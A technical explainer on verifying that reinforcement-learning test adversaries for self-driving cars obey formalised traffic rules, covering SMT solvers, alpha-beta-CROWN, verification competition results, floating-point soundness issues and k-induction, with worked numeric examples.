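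Each adversary can reasonably rely on the others to obey, since all of them are supposed to. But if two drivers each promise to stay in their lane provided the other does, both can swerve without breaking their promise. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits such circular assumptions only because a further computation proves that the agents' safeguards preserve all the obligations at once. Having several adversaries also makes the proof larger. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), which verifies groups of neural agents in an uncertain environment, attributes the added difficulty to the number of networks and time steps and to the dependencies between decisions over time.

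One could put the software of the vehicle under test into the formula instead of making assumptions. This is feasible in the lead-car case because the cruise control is a short equation for the throttle. But the theorem would cover only that version of the software, so an adversary meant for reuse would need a new proof after every update.

The red-light rule depends on a traffic light that follows the same schedule in every training run. A proof that assumes this schedule does not cover any other, but a proof that lets the light change at any moment is impossible, since no car can stop for a light that turns red when the car is one metre from the line. The theorem must therefore specify a minimum length for the yellow phase. The policy also needs the light's colour as an input. Qin and colleagues describe the adversary's state as including the two speeds and the distance between the cars,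 and mention neither the light nor the distance to it. If that list is complete, the policy cannot respond to the light and can at best obey the schedule it was trained on.

### Writing down real traffic rules

Qin and colleagues' rules are short because they wrote them for three situations. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), by contrast, call traffic rules fuzzy and not well defined in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They studied the legal texts for dual carriageways, translated the rules into linear temporal logic, and evaluated them on a public dataset. Linear temporal logic can express that one event follows another, but not how much time may pass between them. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into logic automatically, therefore favours logics with time limits, such as metric temporal logic and STL. It also lists rules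 that other groups had already formalised by hand, for intersections, interstates, safe distances and overtaking.

Much of this work should carry over between countries. Smirnova and colleagues found that, on average, 92 per cent of the 34 Russian traffic signs they studied had an equivalent in the other Vienna Convention signatories they examined. They left out warning signs and signs whose meaning depends on the time of day or the type of vehicle. Some of the remaining signs set rules that depend on the past, such as a speed limit that applies until another sign ends it. Their retrained planner stores the sign in force, and an adversary would need a similar memory for a proof that it obeys such a rule to succeed.

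An adversary needs to obey only the traffic rules whose breach would make a failure uninformative. It can't be bound by a rule against all collisions, because in the lead-car case it succeeds when the vehicle under test runs into it. Censi and colleagues split this rule in two, ranking the avoidance of at-fault collisions above the avoidance of collisions caused by others. An adversary could keep the first rule and drop the second. This requires defining fault as a formula, which is harder than writing down a speed limit.

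Rules can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks, and running several together to find conflicts. This is worth doing before training an adversary, because a proof that the adversary obeys all the rules will fail if it covers even one state where no action does so.

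The yellow-light case contains such a state if the adversary also has a speed limit of 70 km/h. Suppose it is travelling at that speed, 30 metres from the line, with two seconds left before red. It can brake at 6 m/s², and the intersection is 10 metres wide. The car needs 31.5 metres to stop, so it can't stop before the line. At constant speed it covers 38.9 metres in two seconds, but it needs more than 40 to clear the intersection. It must either run the red light or break the speed limit.

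### What it means to satisfy a ranked rulebook

Qin and colleagues require that each adversary "satisfies its rulebook", but they don't define what this means when some rules outrank others. Under the strict reading, the adversary must keep every rule, so their order is irrelevant. No policy can do this from the start state just described, so the designer has to remove that state from X0. Under the ranked reading, the adversary may break a lower rule if that is the only way to keep a higher one. If the red-light rule outranks the speed limit, the adversary may accelerate at 1 m/s² and clear the intersection at 77 km/h.

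But an acceleration of 0.6 m/s² would have been enough, with a top speed of about 74 km/h. The faster car had to break the limit, but not by that much. Under the rulebook order of Censi and colleagues, the slower option is better if the violation is measured by the size of the excess. On this reading, judging whether the policy was obedient requires comparing its action with every alternative it could have chosen.

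Planners for self-driving cars make such comparisons while driving. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Of the five possible paths, the one that hits an obstacle ranks last. The path that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, and it ranks below the best path, which makes similar progress but does return. The planner looks for a good path in one situation at a time, but a proof about a policy must show that in every situation, no available option was better than the one the policy chose.

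With the traffic light on a fixed schedule, this is still a manageable search. A counterexample consists of a state in which the policy speeds, together with an alternative that keeps both rules, and a solver can look for the two at the same time. The vehicle under test makes it harder. Return to the merge, with a speed limit of 25 metres per second as the lower rule and staying ahead as the higher one. Assume that the vehicle under test can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The adversary accelerates at 1 m/s², breaks the limit and stays a metre ahead. Was it forced to? If it had held its speed, the vehicle under test could have passed it. If it had braked, the same would have happened sooner. So the speeding was forced if the following holds:

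`for all alternatives u, there exists e in E: u breaks one of the two rules under e`

Lin and colleagues define the states from which failure is unavoidable in the same way, as those where for every control there is a disturbance that leads to failure. The complete claim about the policy begins with "for all states in which π breaks the lower rule". A counterexample now needs an alternative that keeps both rules against every behaviour in E, so the solver has to find a state and an alternative that work for all those behaviours. This is usually much harder than finding one set of values that satisfies a formula. If the agent has only three accelerations, one can list the alternatives for a single decision, but the solver must still check them against every behaviour of the other car.

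In the example, abandoning the merge would break neither rule. If it is among the alternatives, the speeding was not forced, so the theorem has to include the list of alternatives. Now suppose the vehicle under test never accelerated in the actual run. The recording then shows the adversary speeding for no visible reason, although it had no safe lawful way to complete the merge. Monitoring a run under the ranked reading therefore requires information about what the vehicle under test could have done, as well as the recording.

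*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) compares whole policies instead of single actions. Each rule has a measure of risk, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold. A policy satisfies a rule if its risk is at or below the threshold, and it is optimal if no other policy is strictly better under the rulebook. This suits a designer choosing among policies, but it can be too lenient for checking obedience. If one start state forces every policy to exceed the speed limit by 4 km/h, every policy's worst case is at least 4 km/h. Needlessly exceeding the limit by 3 km/h somewhere else doesn't raise a policy's worst case, so the policy can still count as optimal.

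For test adversaries, the strict reading seems better. Since an adversary can pass up an attack, the designer can usually exclude the states in which rules conflict, or write an exception into the rule, such as "stay below the limit unless you can neither stop before the line nor clear the intersection below the limit". Halder and colleagues warn that listing all such exceptions in advance is cumbersome and often intractable, but this problem is less serious for an adversary with two or three rules in one kind of scene than for a car that has to drive everywhere.

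### The model and the car

A solver proves properties of equations, which only approximate how a car behaves in CARLA or on a road. For example, the equation "next speed equals current speed plus acceleration times step length" leaves out the engine, the gears, the tyres and the slope of the road. Suppose the adversary drives at 43 km/h under a limit of 45 km/h and chooses an acceleration that adds 2 km/h. In the model, it reaches exactly 45 km/h and obeys the limit. If the simulated car responds slightly more strongly than the equation predicts, it breaks the limit even though the proof is correct for the equation.

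The usual remedy is to add an error term w to the equation and prove the rule for every w within a bound. If w can be as large as 1 km/h in either direction, the policy has to aim for 44 km/h or less. The bound must be large enough to cover the real car's deviation from the equation, but each increase forces the adversary to stay further from its limits. If the bound is too large, the adversary may miss failures that a lawful driver could cause.

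*A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor* (2022) shows one way to obtain the bound for a car. The method simulates one time step from each point on a grid covering all permitted states and inputs, using both a simple and a detailed vehicle model, and records the differences. The smallest convex set containing these differences becomes the set of possible errors. Engineers could do the same with CARLA in place of the detailed model, since a simulator can in principle start from any state. But the largest error may lie between grid points, so the result is an estimate unless one can also bound how fast the error changes.

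With a physical car, the bound has to come from measurements. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) build models that predict a set of possible outputs at each step, and choose the error set so that the predictions enclose the measured behaviour (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*). If the predicted set always contains the real system's behaviour and never touches a forbidden region, the real system never enters that region. They also prove that the enclosure still holds when components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Engineers could therefore measure an adversary's brakes and engine separately and combine the two models.

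How closely the model must match the real vehicle depends on the rule. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three degrees of conformance. Reachset conformance means the model's predicted set contains the real output at each step, which is enough for a speed limit. Trace conformance means the model can reproduce each real sequence of outputs as a whole, which is needed for a rule that connects different moments, such as "after the brake light comes on, the car slows down within a second". Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states as well. For a simulated pendulum, models fitted for reachset conformance enclosed about 99 per cent of new test cases step by step but reproduced none as whole sequences, while models fitted for trace conformance reproduced 98 per cent.

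These percentages also show the method's limit. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, a 2024 paper on fitting such models, states that the enclosure can be checked only for a finite number of samples and not proved in general. The theorem about the policy therefore holds with certainty for the model but only with some probability for the car. On a test track, sensing adds another error, because the adversary has to estimate the gap that a simulator would supply exactly. Lin and colleagues handle this by adding a bounded error to the state that the controller sees and proving the claim for every value within the bound.

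Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff's guarantees hold only if the measurements come from the same distribution of situations in which the model is later used. Each round of retraining can break this condition, because the new adversary may brake or steer in ways that the earlier measurements hardly covered. Engineers would then have to measure the car again under the new policy before relying on the old error bound.

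## How does an SMT solver check the agent's next action?

After choosing a rule, a model of the car and a range of states, engineers write the policy itself as a formula. The solver can then search for a state in which the policy picks an action that breaks the rule one step later. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) builds such a query from a condition P on the policy's input, which describes the states to cover, and a condition Q on its output, which describes the violation.

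Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that users have to negate the rule by hand, because VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, can only express the search for a solution. Mistakes in this step are easy to overlook. If an engineer enters "the next speed is within the limit" instead of its negation, the solver returns "sat" for almost any policy, which means only that the policy obeys the rule in at least one state.

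### From a policy to a formula

A Q-table is the easy case, because it is already a finite list. If the table divides speed v into bands of 0.5 m/s and the gap d into bands of 1 metre, each cell becomes one line of the formula:

`if 29.5 ≤ v < 30 and 40 ≤ d < 41, then acceleration = +3`

For speeds up to 30 m/s and gaps up to 100 metres, this gives about 6,000 lines. A simple rule such as a speed limit doesn't need a solver. A short program can go through the cells, add the largest possible change in speed to the top of each band, and compare the result with the limit. The bands make this check stricter than the rule. If the limit is 30 m/s and one step can add 0.3 m/s, a car travelling at 29.6 m/s may lawfully accelerate, but a table that has the car accelerate anywhere in the top band fails, because the band also contains 29.8 m/s.

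The check also covers cells that the agent never visited in training. These cells still hold their initial values, so the agent's action depends on how the program breaks ties. If an agent rarely meets the same state twice, like the one Giamattei and colleagues replicated, most of the counterexamples might come from these cells.

A neural network takes more work. It consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before. This is a linear equation, which solvers handle well. Most networks in this field then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with output h = ReLU(z) becomes an either-or choice:

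`(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)`

The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit, the network is a set of linear equations.

The last layer produces one score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. "The agent accelerates" therefore becomes two comparisons: the score for accelerating is at least as high as the score for braking and the score for holding speed. Because the comparisons use "at least" instead of "more than", the solver treats every action tied for the highest score as a possible choice. It may then report a violation that the program's tie-breaking would have avoided, but it won't miss one.

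### A worked example

Suppose the adversary is a lead car that must keep its speed between 0.1 and 30 m/s. It chooses an acceleration of −3, 0 or +3 m/s² every 0.1 seconds, so each step changes its speed by −0.3, 0 or +0.3 m/s. Its network is tiny, with the gap d and the speed v as inputs and two hidden units:

`h1 = ReLU(30 − d)`
`h2 = ReLU(v − 28)`

`brake = h1`
`hold = 2`
`accelerate = 10 − 4·h2`

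The first unit is active when the follower is less than 30 metres behind, and makes the car brake hard in front of it. The second unit is active above 28 m/s and lowers the score for accelerating as the car nears its limit. The network looks as if it had learned the speed limit. To find out whether it has, the engineer asks for a state in which the car accelerates past 30:

`0.1 ≤ v ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 100`
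`(30 − d ≥ 0 and h1 = 30 − d) or (30 − d ≤ 0 and h1 = 0)`
`(v − 28 ≥ 0 and h2 = v − 28) or (v − 28 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0)`
`10 − 4·h2 ≥ h1 and 10 − 4·h2 ≥ 2`
`v + 0.3 > 30`

The query for the lower limit has the same first three lines. The last two become `h1 ≥ 2 and h1 ≥ 10 − 4·h2` and `v − 0.3 < 0.1`. Holding speed can't break either limit, so these two queries cover every way of breaking the rule in one step. Both are satisfiable, and the solver can return these states:

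| | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Gap d | 50 | 10 |
| Speed v | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| h1, h2 | 0, 1.8 | 20, 0 |
| Score for braking | 0 | 20 |
| Score for holding | 2 | 2 |
| Score for accelerating | 2.8 | 10 |
| Next speed | 30.1 | 0 |

The second unit lowers the score for accelerating too late. That score falls to 2, equal to the score for holding, only at 30 m/s, but the car should stop accelerating at 29.7 m/s. Nothing in the network prevents the car from braking to a standstill, because the score for braking depends only on the gap.

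Random sampling would also have found these faults, because about one state in 140 within the permitted ranges leads to speeding. But if training had produced 8.81 instead of 10 in the score for accelerating, the car would break the limit only at speeds between 29.7 and 29.7025 m/s. That is about one state in 16,600, so 1,000 random tests would miss the fault 94 per cent of the time, whereas the solver would find it as easily as the faults in the original network.

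Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, call a search program a verifier if it always finds a counterexample when one exists, and a falsifier if it may miss one. Finding no counterexample therefore proves that none exists only if the program is a verifier.

### Why a single step is enough for the speed rule

Suppose an engineer has changed the network and both queries now return "unsat". If the car starts at a permitted speed, its next speed is also permitted, because the queries covered every gap from 0 to 100 metres. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the speed stays permitted for the whole run. The speeds from 0.1 to 30 m/s form an invariant, a set of states that the agent never leaves once it is inside. The car can't break the limit between checks either, because the acceleration is constant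 within a step, which keeps the speed between its values at the start and the end.

The proof also holds for every vehicle under test, because the follower affects the lead car's choice only through the gap. However, the queries only cover gaps up to 100 metres, so they don't apply if the follower drops further behind. In this network the first unit is zero at every gap above 30 metres, so the engineer could remove the upper limit. For a trained network, it is easier to have the program give the network a value of 100 for any larger gap.

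A counterexample may be a state that the car never reaches, but this car does reach the speeding states. If it starts at 20 m/s with the follower far behind, it gains 0.3 m/s at every step, reaching 29.9 m/s after 33 steps and 30.2 m/s after 34. Other rules need a query that covers more than one step, because a car can be obeying a red-light rule now and already be unable to stop before the line.

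### Coping with many neurons

A network with n hidden units has 2^n combinations of active and inactive units. With two units, a solver could try all four. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that general-purpose SMT solvers end up working through these combinations in practice, which makes them usable only for very small networks. Even the specialised tools of the time had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

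Katz and colleagues also show that the problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. One can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly for every network. This result describes the worst case, so a solver may not have to try all 2^n combinations, and the networks people train may not be among the hard ones.

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, puts off the either-or choices for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may be outside their permitted ranges, and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex treats the sum entering a ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

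In the query for the lower speed limit, suppose the solver has arrived at d = 50, v = 0.3 and h1 = 12. The score for braking is then higher than the 10 for accelerating, and every linear condition holds. But h1 should be ReLU(30 − 50), which is 0. The solver can repair this by changing the gap d to 18 metres, because 30 − 18 = 12. All the conditions now hold, so the solver has found a counterexample without considering the active and inactive cases of the unit separately. Reluplex splits the problem into those two cases only if such repairs keep failing.

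Solvers also avoid splits by working out bounds in advance. In the query for the upper limit, the speed must be above 29.7, so v − 28 is at least 1.7 and the second unit must be active. In the query for the lower limit, the speed is below 0.4, so the second unit is inactive and accelerating scores 10. The agent can choose braking only if h1 is at least 10, so the first unit must be active and the solver has no splits left to make.

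Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive units. The networks make decisions much as the lead car does. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the best score. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Its successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex with its own engine for linear problems, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), and has since become a general tool for analysing networks.

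Today's fastest tools mostly calculate bounds instead of looking for exact solutions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the method behind the most successful one in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The engineer writes the rule as a quantity that must stay positive for every combination of inputs in a box, which sets a range for each input. The tool then computes a linear function that is never larger than this quantity in the box. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate, and if it is positive, the rule holds throughout the box. If it isn't, the tool splits the box in two and tries again on each half, a method called branch and bound.

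In the lead-car example, the car doesn't brake below 0.4 m/s as long as 10 − h1 is positive. As the gap grows, h1 falls from 30 to 0 and then stays there, so its graph has a kink at 30 metres. The tool replaces the kinked graph with a straight line above it:

| Gaps covered | Line above h1 | Lowest value of 10 minus the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.3·(100 − d) | −20 | Split |
| 50 to 100 | 0 | 10 | Rule holds |
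| 0 to 50 | 0.6·(50 − d) | −20 | Split |
| 25 to 50 | 0.2·(50 − d) | 5 | Rule holds |
| 0 to 25 | 30 − d | −20 | Violation at d = 0 |

The first line approximates h1 poorly. At a gap of 30 metres it gives 21, while h1 is 0. Each split makes the line fit better, and the last row has no kink left, so the line is exact and the negative value is a real violation.

In a deep network, the errors of these lines add up from layer to layer. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the best overall bound, and it can split on whether a unit is active as well as on the inputs. It can also process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues write that SMT solvers such as Z3 and dReal typically scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. Li and colleagues develop alpha-beta-CROWN, but independent tests support their claim about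 speed.

NeuralSAT combines the two approaches. It computes bounds but organises its search like an SMT solver. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive units is impossible, it records the reason and avoids other combinations that would fail in the same way. The choice between these kinds of tool makes little difference to the 2020 proposal, because each can return either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

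All of this assumes that the car's motion is linear, as it is when speed grows by acceleration times time. But air resistance grows with the square of speed, the straight-line distance in Qin and colleagues' lane-change case involves squares and a root, and some networks use smooth curves instead of ReLU. The SMT solver dReal handles such formulas by narrowing the ranges in which a solution could lie. It returns either "unsat", which proves that the formula has no solution, or "delta-sat", which means that the formula has a solution if every condition is loosened by a small amount, delta, that the user chooses. With a delta of 0.001, dReal might report that a car reaching 29.9995 m/s breaks a limit of 30. Such a false alarm wastes some time but doesn't let a violation through. Alpha-beta-CROWN also accepts nonlinear functions and bounds their curves with straight lines above and below.

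### Sizes and times in 2026

The best evidence on speed comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. Five of these sets give an idea of the range. The time limits are averages per problem:

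| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Time limit | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not stated | about 100 seconds | 50 of 50 |
| Image recognition (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition, chosen to be hard | not stated | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

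ACAS Xu is the most useful comparison for a test adversary because its networks also choose among a few actions from a few measurements. Three tools solved all 186 problems, mostly within a few seconds each. When researchers first checked these properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Much of the tools' success depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved only half of the problems.

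The safety certificates require a proof even closer to the one needed for the lead car. A tool has to prove a property over the whole range of states, with the controller and the motion of the system built into the network, whereas most problems in the competition cover small regions around given inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from one photograph. One of the certificate properties is that the system never leaves a safe set, which is the same kind of claim as the lead car's speed rule. These systems have two to six state variables, and three tools solved all twelve certificate problems.

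The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The network is about 10,000 times larger than those of ACAS Xu, but some of the problems allow only a single pixel to change, and none covers every possible image. Small networks can also be hard for some tools to verify. One set of 80 problems, about the stability of a flying robot, uses a network with just 275 parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN and one other tool solved all 80, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 8.

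For an adversary with three inputs, three actions and a few hundred units, a query about the next step should therefore take seconds. Speed matters because the loop checks the agent again after every round of retraining. An adversary that drives from camera images would be harder to check, mainly because nobody can write down which images show a gap of 10 metres.

### How far to trust an "unsat"

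Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An "unsat" result is harder to check, and it can be wrong if the program that drives the car computes something slightly different from the formula or if the solver contains an error.

Solvers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. Suppose the lead car is travelling at 0.4 m/s and brakes, which reduces its speed by 0.1 × 3. Its exact new speed is 0.1 m/s, which is allowed. But in the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 × 3 is slightly more than 0.3, so the program computes a speed of 0.09999999999999998 and breaks the rule despite the proof. This breach is harmless, but rounding can also change which of two nearly equal scores is higher, making the car accelerate when it holds its speed in the proof.

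Engineers can guard against both effects by adding margins. They can require the next speed to stay between 0.101 and 29.999, and count an action as a possible choice whenever its score is within a small margin of the highest score. This works if they know how large the rounding errors can get.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that an attacker can make the errors as large as they like. They use the fact that the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They modified a network that reads handwritten digits, adding units that detect this difference and using them to switch the network's answers to wrong ones. On the same graphics processor and software, one such network classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly in batches of ten,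 but only 0.11 per cent one at a time.

They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including earlier versions of the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest of the order-dependent backdoors. None detected the hardest of these, or the backdoor that responds to a change in numerical precision. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), had already used rounding errors to find inputs on which two verifiers were wrong.

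Engineers who train their own adversary have little reason to fear a deliberate backdoor, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce sums like these by accident. Szász and colleagues give two conditions for bounds to be reliable for the running program: it must always add in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same precision and rounding. A small network on a single processor core could probably meet them. A network that trains in large batches on a graphics processor and then drives the car one decision at a time might behave differently in the two settings, so the verifier should follow the arithmetic used for driving.

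Errors in the solvers themselves are more ordinary. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, a new tool, gave 955. Many of these were probably harmless, since the count includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

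The competition is much better at catching false counterexamples than false proofs. The organisers generally don't know the right answer, so they accept "unsat" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, only samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. Its developer says its "unsat" results are not proofs, but all 115 that it reported for the ACAS Xu properties counted as correct.

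Alpha-beta-CROWN proved that the property holds in 34 of the 50 adaptive cruise control problems, while two other tools each found counterexamples in 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one problem received both verdicts, yet none of the three tools lost points. A new rule on rounding probably explains this. If a counterexample is valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it earns full points but doesn't refute another tool's proof. For a speed limit, a disagreement this small hardly matters, and adding a margin to the query would resolve it.

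A stronger safeguard is to have the solver write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes such a proof as a tree that records every split on whether a unit is active or inactive. At the end of each branch, only linear conditions remain, and the proof gives a multiplier for each one. Scaling each condition by its multiplier and adding the results produces an obvious contradiction.

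In one simple case of the query for the upper speed limit, the second unit is inactive, so the speed v is at most 28. Breaking the limit requires v to be above 29.7, or −v < −29.7. With a multiplier of 1 for each, the two conditions add up to 0 < −1.7, which is false. The solver may have searched a long time for the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the tree leaves out no case.

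These proofs tend to be extremely large because the solver records every bound it derives, even those the proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average, depending on the set of problems, and cut the time to check them by 30 to 88 per cent. Verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer, which adds little time for a small adversary whose queries take seconds.

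The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe them as a long-term goal. A checked proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the solver, but it applies to exact numbers, so engineers also need the margins for the running program.

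## How are rules checked over many time steps?

Checking only the next action is enough to verify that an agent obeys a speed limit, but a red-light rule has to be checked over several time steps. In Qin and colleagues' yellow-light case, the adversary starts 30 metres from the stop line, two seconds before the light turns red. It must either average more than 20 m/s (72 km/h) to clear an intersection 10 metres wide in that time or stop before the line.

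Suppose the adversary starts at 18 m/s. Once a second it chooses to brake at 6 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 3 m/s², and no speed limit applies. At the start it can still obey in two ways. Full braking stops it after 27 metres, 3 metres before the line, and full acceleration takes it 42 metres, 2 metres past the far edge. Its first choice leads to one of these situations, with one second left before red:

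| First second | Distance to line | Speed | Spare distance if it now brakes | Spare distance if it now accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 15 m | 12 m/s | 3 m | −11.5 m |
| Hold | 12 m | 18 m/s | −15 m | −2.5 m |
| Accelerate | 10.5 m | 21 m/s | −26.25 m | 2 m |

A car that holds its speed breaks no rule in the first second, because the light is still yellow. After that second, however, it can no longer avoid being in the intersection when the light turns red. Its state is then in the losing set, which contains all states from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking a rule. With one second left and 12 metres to go, a car is in the losing set if its speed is above 12 m/s and at most 20.5 m/s.

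A query that covers only the next second finds no violation if the car holds its speed at the start. One second later, the same query finds a violation that no choice can prevent. To catch the mistake when the car makes it, the check must either cover more time steps or forbid the car from entering the losing set.

### Unrolling the run

The most direct way to look further ahead is to write out the whole run as one formula. Let d be the distance to the line, v the speed and π the policy, which also receives the time left until red. For start speeds between 17 and 19 m/s, the query for the first two seconds is:

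`d0 = 30 and 17 ≤ v0 ≤ 19`
`a0 = π(d0, v0, 2) and d1 = d0 − v0 − a0/2 and v1 = v0 + a0`
`a1 = π(d1, v1, 1) and d2 = d1 − v1 − a1/2 and v2 = v1 + a1`
`−10 ≤ d2 ≤ 0`

The second and third lines each contain a full copy of the network and the car's equations. If the policy also observes the vehicle under test, each copy needs new variables for that vehicle's behaviour, and the solver may assign them any values the proof allows. If the result is "sat", the solver returns a complete run from a permitted start, which an engineer can replay in the simulator.

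An "unsat" result covers only the time steps in the formula. For example, a car that brakes for one second and holds its speed for the next is 3 metres before the line when the light turns red. It passes this query, but it is travelling at 12 m/s and can't stop in time. The formula has to cover every step until each car has either stopped or left the intersection.

It also checks the car's position only at the end of each step. At 20 m/s, a car can enter and leave the intersection on red within a one-second step, so the check would miss it. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car moves only 2 metres per step and the check would catch it, but this needs ten times as many copies.

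Each copy of the network adds to the solver's work. A network with 300 ReLU units, copied 20 times, gives the solver 6,000 units that may be active or inactive, and a second learned adversary adds another network to every step. Amir and colleagues used this method, called bounded model checking, in the first version of whiRL, their tool for verifying agents trained by reinforcement learning. That version found violations, but it could prove useful properties only under strong assumptions, such as that runs end after very few steps.

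Unrolling is more useful for an adversary than for a controller that has to work indefinitely, because test runs end. Qin and colleagues' lead-car runs have 20 steps, so a proof for 20 steps covers the whole run. But unrolling a 20-second run with ten decisions per second would require 200 copies of the network.

### Proofs for runs of any length

The speed rule didn't need copies because the permitted speeds formed an invariant. They may not form one if the car responds with a delay. Suppose the lead car chooses at each step to change its speed by −0.3, 0 or +0.3 m/s, but the change takes effect one step later. The state now includes p, the change that has been chosen but not yet applied. The limit is 30 m/s, and the policy chooses to accelerate only at speeds up to 29.4 m/s.

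A one-step query returns a car at 29.9 m/s with p = +0.3, which would reach 30.2 m/s. This is a false alarm, because no run reaches that starting state. The car must have been travelling at 29.4 m/s or less when it chose to accelerate, so its speed is at most 29.7 m/s when that change is about to take effect.

The k-induction method removes such alarms by having the solver search for k consecutive steps that end in a violation. The sequence may begin in any state, even one that no run can reach. With k = 2, the speeds in the example are at most 29.4, 29.7 and 30 m/s, so no such sequence exists. The rule then holds for runs of any length, provided that a separate query finds no violation in the first steps from the permitted starting states. If the solver finds a sequence that begins in any other state, the result is inconclusive, and Amir and colleagues try again with a larger k.

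The same idea works for rules that require something to happen eventually. One example is Aurora, a learned program that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora should eventually increase its rate. The solver searches for k consecutive states under excellent conditions without an increase. If there are none, an increase always comes within k steps. An engineer could use the same method to check that an adversary returns to its lane after overtaking.

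Instead of increasing k, one can strengthen the invariant. In the delay example, adding the condition v + p ≤ 30 is enough. This condition keeps the next speed, v + p, within the limit. If the car chooses to accelerate when its speed is 29.4 m/s or less, its next speed is at most 29.7 m/s and the condition still holds. A one-step query can now prove the rule.

For the yellow light, the invariant consists of the states outside the losing set. While the light is yellow and t seconds remain, these are the states in which the car can still stop or still get across:

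`d ≥ v²/12 or v·t + 1.5·t² > d + 10`

The engineer asks the solver for a state that satisfies this condition but from which the policy's choice leads to a state that violates it. If the policy holds its speed at 18 m/s in the example, the solver finds the mistake immediately, using a single copy of the network. The squared terms make the formula nonlinear, but dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN accept nonlinear formulas.

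This looks like the easiest of the available proofs for the red-light rule, because the condition follows from the car's braking and acceleration. Rules that involve other cars are harder to prove. For example, proving that the adversary stays ahead during a merge requires an invariant that allows for everything the vehicle under test might do.

### Learning the invariant

If nobody can write down an invariant, a neural network can learn one, usually in the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function that is positive on all start states, negative on all states that break the rule, and stays positive from one step to the next once it is positive. A run that begins in a start state can therefore never break the rule.

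In the yellow-light example, the larger of the two spare distances is a barrier certificate for any policy that always keeps it above zero. This distance is 3 metres at the start, 3 after braking and 2 after accelerating, but −2.5 after holding speed.

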